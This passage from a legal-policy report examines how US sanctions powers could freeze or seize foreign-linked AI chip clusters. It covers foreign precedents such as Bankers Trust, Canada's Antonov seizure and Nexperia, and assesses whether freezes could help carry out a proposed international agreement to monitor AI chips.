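| Ralls (wind farms) | 1 year 10 months | $1.6 billion |
| The Diegelmanns (gold trading) | About 2 years | About $1.5 billion |
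| Nabizada (terrorism listing) | More than 4 years | Less than $0.5 billion |
| Al Haramain (charity) | 7 years 7 months | Nothing |
| Acadia (cooling fans) | 8 years 10 months | Nothing |
| Paradissiotis (stock options) | About 11 years | Nothing |

### Owners inside and outside the country

An American company has constitutional rights regardless of where its investors live, so the Delaware company is the best plaintiff in the example. It may struggle to pay for the case, because the freeze covers its money. It would need a license to pay its lawyers from blocked funds, or investors who can pay from abroad.

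A foreigner with property in the United States can invoke the Fifth Amendment to protect it. Katsas accepted that Albanese might have had a due process or compensation claim over her condominium in Washington, although the First Amendment didn't protect what she wrote abroad. His court had earlier allowed a due process claim by a foreign group with an "overt presence" in the country and a small bank account. A foreign entity with neither property nor presence in the country has no constitutional rights.

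Anyone who owns a chip in Texas has American property. The second investor's shares and the bank's lien should count as well. A foreign customer who rents computing time by the hour probably has only a contract, so it would have to rely on the APA, as the Diegelmanns did.

The sovereign fund may have no due process rights, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that a foreign state isn't a "person" under the Due Process Clause. If a court treats the fund as part of its state, the fund can argue that the order exceeds the limits of IEEPA, but not that the government failed to give it notice. The fund would probably do best to let the company sue.

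The table ranks the claims with the most promising first. It assumes that the vesting order relies on the 2001 power.

| Claim | Against a freeze | Against a forced sale | Against a vesting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order goes beyond IEEPA | Weak, unless the foreign stake is very small | Fair, because the act mentions transfers but not sales | Strong if there are no hostilities or the owner took no part in them, otherwise weak |
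| The government gave no notice or reasons | Fair, but it usually wins only an explanation | Strong if the owner had no chance to object first | Fair, because a hearing afterwards may be enough |
| The government owes compensation | Weak | Weak if the owner keeps a claim to the proceeds, fair for a lender who loses its lien | Strong for friendly foreigners, hopeless for wartime enemies |
| The government had no warrant | Fair for an American company in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain in Texas | Weak if a valid freeze came first | Weak and largely untested |
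| The government got the facts wrong | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless the owner can clearly disprove a role in the hostilities |

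## Chips held abroad and foreign retaliation

A blocking order works on a cluster in Texas because everyone who keeps the cluster running has to obey American law. If the cluster is in London or Abu Dhabi, many of the people running it don't have to, and the US government can't send agents to replace them.

### Whom an American order binds

Sanctions orders bind "US persons". The term usually covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies formed under American law, and anyone in the United States. A company's foreign branches are part of the company, so the orders bind them too. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company formed under foreign law, and most sanctions programs don't bind it, even if an American parent owns all its shares. The programs against Cuba and Iran are the main exceptions.

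Suppose an American cloud company rents out 10,000 chips in London, and OFAC blocks the customer. If the company runs the London site itself, it must cut the customer off. If an English subsidiary runs the site, American law generally lets the subsidiary keep serving the customer, but only without help from Americans, who may not approve or assist a deal they couldn't make themselves. Few subsidiaries could manage that for long, because the parent probably writes the software that assigns work to the chips, controls the logins and employs the engineers who fix serious faults.

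The government can therefore make some foreign clusters hard to use without authority over the buildings that house them. But it needs the host country's agreement to inspect the chips, unplug them or ship them home.

### The Libyan bank's money in London

A customer who loses access might sue, and a foreign judge may not accept the American order as an excuse. On January 8, 1986, President Reagan froze the property of the Libyan government. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank, which had ties to that government, had accounts in New York and London with Bankers Trust, an American bank. According to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co.*, Bankers Trust should have moved about $165.2 million from New York to London on the afternoon before the freeze.

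Bankers Trust refused to pay out the London account, and the Libyan bank sued in England for almost $300 million that, according to *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, was or should have been in it. In September 1987 Judge Staughton ordered Bankers Trust to pay.

The judge concluded that English law probably governed part of the banking arrangement and New York law the rest, and that a court may treat a bank's branch as separate from its head office for some purposes. *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* (1988), a case note from the American Society of International Law, gives his reasoning. Because English law governed the London account, the American order excused Bankers Trust from paying only if payment would require it to do something illegal in New York.

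Bankers Trust argued that it would, because banks settle large dollar payments through clearing systems in the United States. But Staughton regarded a customer's right to demand cash as "fundamental", and Bankers Trust could hand over cash in London without using those systems. Another English judge followed him on most points when the same Libyan bank sued Manufacturers Hanover Trust.

A cloud company's liability would similarly depend on whether it can run the customer's jobs in London without anyone breaking the law in the United States. If local staff control the machines and the logins, it probably can, and an English court could hold it liable for cutting the customer off. If every login has to pass through a server in Virginia, the company has a better defense than Bankers Trust had, because the customer can't ask for the service in another form. Either way, a court is more likely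 to award damages than to order the company to keep the chips running. The company can also protect itself with a contract clause that excuses it from serving customers under sanctions.

Reporting the chips to OFAC carries a smaller risk. The Libyan bank complained that Bankers Trust had told the Federal Reserve Bank about its account on January 7 and 8. Staughton rejected the claim because the disclosure had caused no loss, and he thought, tentatively, that the public interest might justify it. A cloud customer whose reserved cluster appears in a report to OFAC could make the same complaint, and might be able to show a loss.

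### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, announced a cluster called Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. It will be part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). The cluster is meant to have 1 gigawatt, ten times the power of the example data center.

Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to an official statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. The ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last updated on November 18, 2026, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. Epoch counted no computing power in operation at that date. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026,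 at a cost of $7.6 billion, and the full gigawatt for January 2028, at $37.9 billion. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the real schedule could be quite different.

The United States has more leverage over this site through export controls than through sanctions. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes how the Biden administration offered American computing power "with strings attached" through license conditions. The Trump administration has approved exports of advanced chips to G42, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department said the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements. The detailed terms aren't public, because the government normally keeps export licenses confidential. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

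In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had discussed cutting off G42's direct access to the chips, according to a reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 was then due to get about 20% of the chips in the deal.

If relations broke down and the President blocked G42's property, OpenAI would have to stop using the chips, and Oracle would have to stop operating them. The Commerce Department could halt further shipments, including spare parts, and G42 would need American permission to send the chips to a third country. The cluster would probably stop, at least for a while. But G42 would still have the machines. It could hire engineers from elsewhere and look for customers willing to risk American sanctions.

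Even a war would add little to the President's power over these machines, because the 2001 power to take title covers only property subject to American jurisdiction. He could argue that Oracle's control of the machines brings them under that jurisdiction, but an Emirati court is unlikely to enforce the change of title.

If Oracle owned the chips, an American order would bind the owner directly, but the President would need to find a foreign interest in them, such as a long lease to an Emirati customer. Oracle would still need the host government's cooperation to take the chips out of the country.

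### Canada's power to take title in peacetime

The host country can physically close a data center, so its law matters more to chips held abroad than American law does. Since June 2022, Canada has been able to take title to the property of sanctioned people, companies and states in peacetime without proving a crime, which the United States usually cannot do.

The Government of Canada's *Special Economic Measures Act* (1992), as amended, lets the cabinet order the seizure of property in Canada that a sanctioned party owns or controls. The cabinet must first conclude that one of four circumstances exists, such as a grave breach of international peace that is likely to cause a serious international crisis. For the property to be forfeited, the foreign minister must then apply to a court in the province where it is located. The judge must order forfeiture if the seizure order covers the property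 and the party named in the order owns or controls it.

Innocent lenders and co-owners have 30 days from the forfeiture to ask the court for the value of their interest. The owner owes the government the cost of the seizure. The government may spend the proceeds only to rebuild a country the breach has harmed, restore peace or compensate victims.

If the example data center were in Toronto, the sovereign fund's 45% stake might be enough for Canada to take all 50,000 chips. Canadian law treats a company's property as belonging to anyone who can direct its activities or change its board, while OFAC's automatic rule counts only ownership. The foreign bank could claim the value of its lien, but the pension fund would have a weaker claim because it is a shareholder.

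#### The Antonov in Toronto

Canada's main attempt to use this power has been slow. A giant Russian cargo plane, an Antonov An-124, landed in Toronto with COVID-19 tests in February 2022. Canada closed its airspace to Russian aircraft before it could leave, then seized the plane in June 2023. The Moscow Times' *Canada Moves to Give Ukraine Stranded Russian Cargo Plane* (2025) gives its value as about $300 million.

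Establishing who owned the plane was harder than locating it. In February 2025 the Canadian government replaced its seizure order to add four more suspected owners or controllers, including an Irish company, a Dutch company and the Russian bank Sberbank. It did not consult the public first, because publishing the names could have led the owners to rearrange their holdings, according to Canada Gazette's *Order Respecting the Seizure of Property Situated in Canada (Aircraft RA-82078)* (2025). The next month, the government applied to an Ontario court for forfeiture of the plane.

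In August 2026 a Canadian federal judge upheld the sanctions on Volga-Dnepr Airlines, the Russian carrier whose plane is grounded in Toronto. She gave the foreign minister "wide deference", according to Tsekouras (2026) in *Massive Russian plane to remain grounded at Toronto’s Pearson airport*. The airline's founder has appealed, according to ch-aviation's *Isaykin appeals Canadian ruling upholding Russia sanctions*. There is no sign that the Ontario court has ordered forfeiture.

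More than three years passed between the seizure and the August ruling. The example cluster would have lost more than 60% of its book value in that time, and storing it would have cost far more than parking the plane. The Kyiv Independent's *A million-dollar parking fee* put the plane's parking fees at about US$1.1 million over almost four years, which is less than a tenth of one month's rent for the example data center.

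The airline is also seeking the plane's return, or at least US$100 million, under an investment treaty that Canada signed with the Soviet Union. The Government of Canada's *Volga-Dnepr Airlines LLC v. Canada* lists the arbitration as active. Canada's main objection is that the airline only leases the plane, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 3*. A freeze alone can also lead to a treaty claim. In January 2026 Igor Makarov, another target of Canada's Russia sanctions, filed one for at least CA$350 million to challenge his place on the sanctions list, according to the Government of Canada's *Igor Makarov v. Canada*.

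### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

The Netherlands used a milder power and faced much stronger retaliation. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive was moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own.

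The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that the order was meant to keep Nexperia's products available to Europe in an emergency, and that normal production could continue. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* says that the order could last no more than a year.

In October the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. Other Nexperia directors had started the case, and the Dutch government says it played no part in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns the shares but lost its voting majority. An American President who vested 55% of the example company's shares would gain similar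 control, but would also end the foreigners' ownership.

China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company assembled and tested many of its chips. The law firm CMS describes the result as a production crisis across the global car industry. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order, citing steps China had taken to restore supplies. The Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in force, so the dispute continued.

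When the court ordered an investigation in February 2026, it found a split between Nexperia's Chinese operations and its European and Southeast Asian ones. In May, Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In August, the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

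On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing the search for new investors. Fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the state outlet Global Times.

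Both sides have lost a great deal. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for its Chinese plants. An AI company with clusters in both Texas and Shanghai could split in the same way, with each government controlling the machines in its own territory.

### How other governments can hit back

China retaliated against the Dutch even though Wingtech kept title to its shares. A President who froze hardware instead of confiscating it could therefore still face retaliation, and China has several ways to carry it out.

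China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the property in China of people and organizations that help make or carry out foreign measures the government considers discriminatory. The law also forbids companies in China to carry out such measures, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Rules issued in March 2025 specify that the property can include shares and intellectual property, and that countermeasures can include limits on trade, investment and data transfers. So if an American company's Shanghai subsidiary cut off a Chinese customer to comply with a freeze, the customer could sue it there. The subsidiary's position would resemble that of Bankers Trust in London, except that the Chinese law was written for such cases.

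China can also withhold materials. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip export controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some semiconductors. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several rare earth elements, which go into motors, magnets and many electronic parts. Restrictions like these could do more damage than a matching freeze on American chips in China, where there are probably few large American-owned AI clusters.

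Russia has taken control of foreign companies' local businesses under an April 2023 decree, which lets its government put assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. It first used the decree on the Russian power businesses of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July 2023 it took control of the Russian operations of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg. The owners kept formal title but lost control, much as Yuching did in the Netherlands. Danone and Carlsberg later sold their Russian businesses.

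If the President froze an Emirati fund's chips in Texas, the United Arab Emirates could retaliate more directly by taking over the American-operated cluster in Abu Dhabi. That cluster will be worth far more than the example data center if its owners complete it.

### Whether investors would stay away

Foreign investors might also stop financing American data centers. That would matter to a company like the one in the example, where foreigners have 82% of the money at stake.

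Past freezes on hostile states don't seem to have driven away foreign investment. Foreign direct investment in the United States more than tripled in the six years after President Carter froze Iran's assets in 1979. Presidents have since declared dozens of emergencies under IEEPA without any obvious flight of foreign capital.

The 2022 freeze on Russia's reserves offers more support for the worry. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice their average pace over the previous decade. A central bank can keep gold at home, where no American order applies. But foreigners' total holdings of US government debt were higher three years after the freeze than before it. Interest rates, inflation and trade affect both figures, so neither isolates the effect of the freeze.

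This record is much less informative about allied or neutral investors, because the United States has rarely set out to freeze their property in peacetime. Most of them could assume that sanctions were aimed at others. An order against a friendly country's fund would give them reason to doubt that assumption.

Lenders would probably react first. If the sovereign fund saw a 1% chance each year of losing its whole $450 million stake, it would want about $4.5 million a year in extra profit, a modest amount for an investor expecting a high return. The same risk on the foreign bank's $1.5 billion loan would cost the bank $15 million a year, so it would need to charge another percentage point of interest. Many data center loans have margins too thin to absorb that.

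Foreign investors who left Texas would still need a US export license to install the leading AI chips in their home countries, because those chips are American designs. But once the chips were there, the United States would find them much harder to freeze. A broad order against friendly investors could therefore encourage them to build their next clusters where US orders are hardest to enforce. They would have much less reason to leave if the order named only the hostile owner and came with licenses letting other investors sell their stakes or collect their loan payments.

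## How far these powers could carry out an agreement to gather AI chips

Investors would find it harder to move their clusters out of reach if the countries that host AI chips agreed to monitor all the chips. No such agreement exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a full draft with commentary in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what governments could sign.

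### What the draft would require

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. That limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Members would monitor AI chips to enforce the ban.

The monitoring would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed that threshold if they were in the same building. The example data center's 50,000 chips would have more than 3,000 times the threshold capacity, even if each were only as fast as an H100.

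Each country would have 120 days to bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors and instruments would monitor the chips continuously. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off. The agreement would have no end date, and a country leaving it would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its clusters.

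Owners would keep title to their chips. A large data center could become a monitored facility where it stands, so the example company could leave its chips in Texas and keep running existing models on them. Clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s would usually have to move, and their owners would use them remotely. The government would therefore need power to inspect the chips and limit their use, but it wouldn't need to own them.

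Scher and colleagues suggest the United States could use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. At the 2025 price, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Congress passed to make American companies comply with that treaty. The Act is the better model because it regulates private companies without buying them out.

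### The talks in late 2026

The US and China were discussing AI in late 2026, but their public statements do not show that they discussed gathering chips. After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident.

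Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two men were far apart on anything broader (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

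Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage path to their agreement. The first stage includes joint declarations and the second includes secure communication channels, so the talks had produced a small part of each stage. The third includes negotiations on gathering chips.

### How many chips a freeze could reach

If the agreement existed but Congress had not yet passed a law to carry it out, the President could freeze only chips in which a foreigner has an interest. Nobody seems to have published a count of those chips.

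Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Total sales by the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

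These figures leave out most of what a sanctions lawyer would want to know. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and doesn't follow legal title, so it may credit a company with chips that outside investors partly own or that serve as collateral for a loan. It also doesn't track which country the chips are in or break down the many smaller owners, and it excludes chips smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there.

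An estimate of the freeze's reach therefore has to rely on guesses. The 71% figure does set a ceiling: foreign companies can own at most 29% of the total, and really less, because American companies such as SpaceX and Tesla own some of that remainder. The low and high cases below assume the following:

- Foreigners own 10% or 20% of the world's AI computing power.
- Of that foreign-owned share, 10% or 25% is in the United States.
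- American companies keep 20% or 40% of their chips abroad.
- A foreign co-owner or lender has a stake in 5% or 25% of the American-owned chips in the United States.

| Group | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States, foreign-owned | 10% × 10% = 1% | 20% × 25% = 5% |
| In the United States, American-owned with a foreign co-owner or lender | 90% × 80% × 5% = about 4% | 80% × 60% × 25% = 12% |
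| In the United States, American-owned with no foreign stake except ordinary shareholders | 90% × 80% × 95% = about 68% | 80% × 60% × 75% = 36% |
| Abroad, whoever owns them | 10% × 90% + 90% × 20% = 27% | 20% × 75% + 80% × 40% = 47% |

A freeze could plausibly reach only the first two groups. Together they make up 5% to 17% of the world's total, or 1 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. They make up 6% to 32% of the chips in the United States. The range is wide mainly because little is public about who finances data centers. A survey of lenders would narrow it more than a better count of chips would.

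Even the second group is doubtful, because an ordinary order against a minority shareholder would leave the chips running.

The third group is the largest in the low case and still more than a third of the total in the high case. It includes most of the American clusters of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The President could reach them only by arguing that a few foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in the whole company, and courts would probably reject that argument.

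The agreement would make the host country responsible for chips abroad. American companies would own about two thirds of those chips either way, and they have to obey American orders anywhere. But IEEPA would still apply only if a foreign country or national had an interest in the chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. If the work divides evenly among the chips, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours, and a cluster like the example data center would need less than six. A freeze that stopped every foreign-linked cluster in the country but left one large American cluster running would therefore not enforce the ban.

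### Whether the danger is foreign enough

IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least in "substantial part" from outside the United States. If the danger is that anybody might build a superintelligence, much of it comes from inside the country, since American companies own most of the computing power. But a substantial part doesn't have to be the larger part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, foreign developers could cause the same catastrophe even if every American laboratory closed, and a President could reasonably put that in a finding.

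The rule that a President may use these powers only against the declared threat is a bigger obstacle. Freezing a cluster on which a hostile state is training a dangerous model clearly deals with the threat. A loan from a Canadian bank brings an American company's cluster within the statute, but freezing that cluster doesn't deal with the threat, because the bank isn't training anything.

Because a promise to China is not in itself a threat, the President would have to declare an emergency over unmonitored AI development abroad and present the agreement as the remedy. The government could then argue that China will gather its chips only if the United States does the same, so freezing clusters in Texas reduces the danger from clusters in China. *Dames & Moore* gives this argument some support, because the Supreme Court there let a President use IEEPA to carry out a bargain with Iran.

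But that bargain resolved the hostage crisis that had led the President to declare the emergency, and the assets he moved belonged to the country that had agreed to the deal. Most of the chips would belong to people who had not agreed to any deal. The argument is also too broad, since it would allow any measure against foreign-linked property that another government demanded in return for a concession.

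A resolution of the UN Security Council would help, as it did when President George H. W. Bush moved Iraqi money in 1992. The United States and China are permanent members and could propose one together, though Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. The statute that lets Presidents carry out such resolutions mainly covers economic relations with foreigners, so it would do little about chips that only Americans own.

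#### Treating a partner's companies as the threat

If China had joined the agreement and was keeping to it, a finding that Chinese companies in general were an extraordinary threat would be hard to defend and a strange way to treat a partner. But a threat can also come from private actors. The 2015 cyber emergency, for example, covers hackers whether or not a state employs them. If one Chinese company refused to register 20,000 chips in Virginia, the President could name that company and its chips, and the Chinese government might welcome it.

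The powers are best suited to countries that stay outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions as a standard way to pressure these countries, and list asset restrictions among the steps to try before cyberattacks or military force. Members would promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions. An order against clusters that a holdout state owns in Texas would be much like an ordinary sanctions program, since it would have a foreign target and address a threat from abroad.

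### What legal writers have made of IEEPA

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the laws a President could use to track and license advanced AI without new legislation. It counts IEEPA among the more promising ones and suggests, for example, that the government could make American laboratories pass safety evaluations before they sell AI subscriptions abroad. But its short answer is that existing laws could not support a complete system.

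The survey predates the tariff ruling, which made ambitious readings of IEEPA riskier, and it considers licensing rather than a treaty. It describes a modest use of IEEPA, in which President Biden relied on the cyber emergency for rules that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. According to LawAI, this caused much less controversy than his use of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their models. The cloud rules were about foreigners, while the reporting rules were mostly about Americans.

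Others are split along similar lines. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, included IEEPA in a list of powers the White House could use on AI, though it meant the list to start a discussion. A Lawfare article on whether the President could make companies submit their models for vetting said that IEEPA could be "dismissed fairly easily". The two views are compatible, since a law can work against foreign customers without being any use for vetting an American company's model.

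*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal framework for restricting dangerous AI research, shares an author with the draft agreement and has a section titled "Authority Must Flow From Congress".

### Freezing compared with verification

Even for the chips it reaches, a freeze does a different job from the one the agreement requires.

| What verification needs | Under the draft agreement | Under a freeze |
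|---|---|---|
| A count of the chips | Register within 120 days, updated every 90 days | Holder's report within 10 business days, then once a year |
| Proof that they are idle or in permitted use | Continuous checks on site | A ban on use, with no routine checks |
| Access for foreign inspectors | Required | Not included |
| Control over movement | 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval | No movement without a license |
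| Permanence | No end date, 12 months' notice to leave | Yearly renewal, and the President can end it at any time |

A freeze does well on the first count and on movement, and OFAC could improve the rest by requiring meters, seals and more frequent reports. Admitting foreign inspectors is harder, because a freeze controls what people do with foreign-linked property, and it is a stretch to read that as requiring an American landlord to let Chinese officials into the building.

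Licenses offer a way around this. OFAC could block a cluster, then license the owner to run it on condition that they register every chip, train nothing above the limits and admit the coalition's inspectors. The owner of a $2.5 billion cluster would have strong reason to accept, as would a landlord who wants to keep collecting rent. Because the conditions raise no money and relate directly to the threat, they should be legally safer than the fee, which the tariff ruling makes risky. The freeze would in effect become a small monitoring program for foreign-linked chips.

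Licenses can't make the arrangement permanent. China would have to give up computing power relying on an order that the current President or the next one could quickly revoke. An act of Congress isn't permanent either, but repealing one takes both houses and usually the President's signature.

### The case for a stopgap, and the case against

The main reason to use a freeze while Congress legislates is speed. A President can sign an order on the day the agreement takes effect, while Congress could easily take most of the 120 days. During those weeks, a foreign owner who dislikes the agreement could ship chips abroad, sell them to a front company or split a cluster into pieces below the threshold. A freeze would immediately make all of that illegal.

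The reports would also arrive early enough to be useful. Scher and colleagues mention a faster alternative to their own schedule, in which countries declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. OFAC's deadline of 10 business days falls between those two deadlines. If the owners had a license to keep operating under inspection, they would lose far less than in a two-year shutdown. Congress could then write its law with a partial register already available.

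The first objection to such an order is that it would cover only chips in which a foreigner has an interest. If two identical clusters differed only in their lenders, the order would cover the one with a foreign lender and not the one with an American lender. The owner of the first could escape any future order by refinancing with an American lender. The largest clusters in the country, which would worry China most, would keep running. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, and an American program that covered Chinese-linked chips but left out Google's would confirm that suspicion.

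A loss in court would be worse than a slow start. If a judge suspended the order in the third month because it didn't address a foreign threat, the United States would publicly miss its deadline, and opponents in Congress could quote the ruling. Allied investors affected by the order might also still resent it after the agreement ended.

The stopgap may also be unnecessary for political reasons. A formal treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A President who can get that consent for a plan to monitor every large AI cluster can probably get a statute too, and could ask for both at once, with the statute taking effect on the same day as the treaty. The President would need IEEPA most if he had made the deal without the Senate, but a court would also be most suspicious of its use in that case.

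On balance, a freeze is worth using against named foreign owners who refuse to register their chips, with a license ready for any who later agree to register. The case for freezing every cluster with a foreign lender is much weaker. Such a freeze would affect many owners who pose no foreign threat and still miss the American-owned clusters that the agreement most needs to cover.
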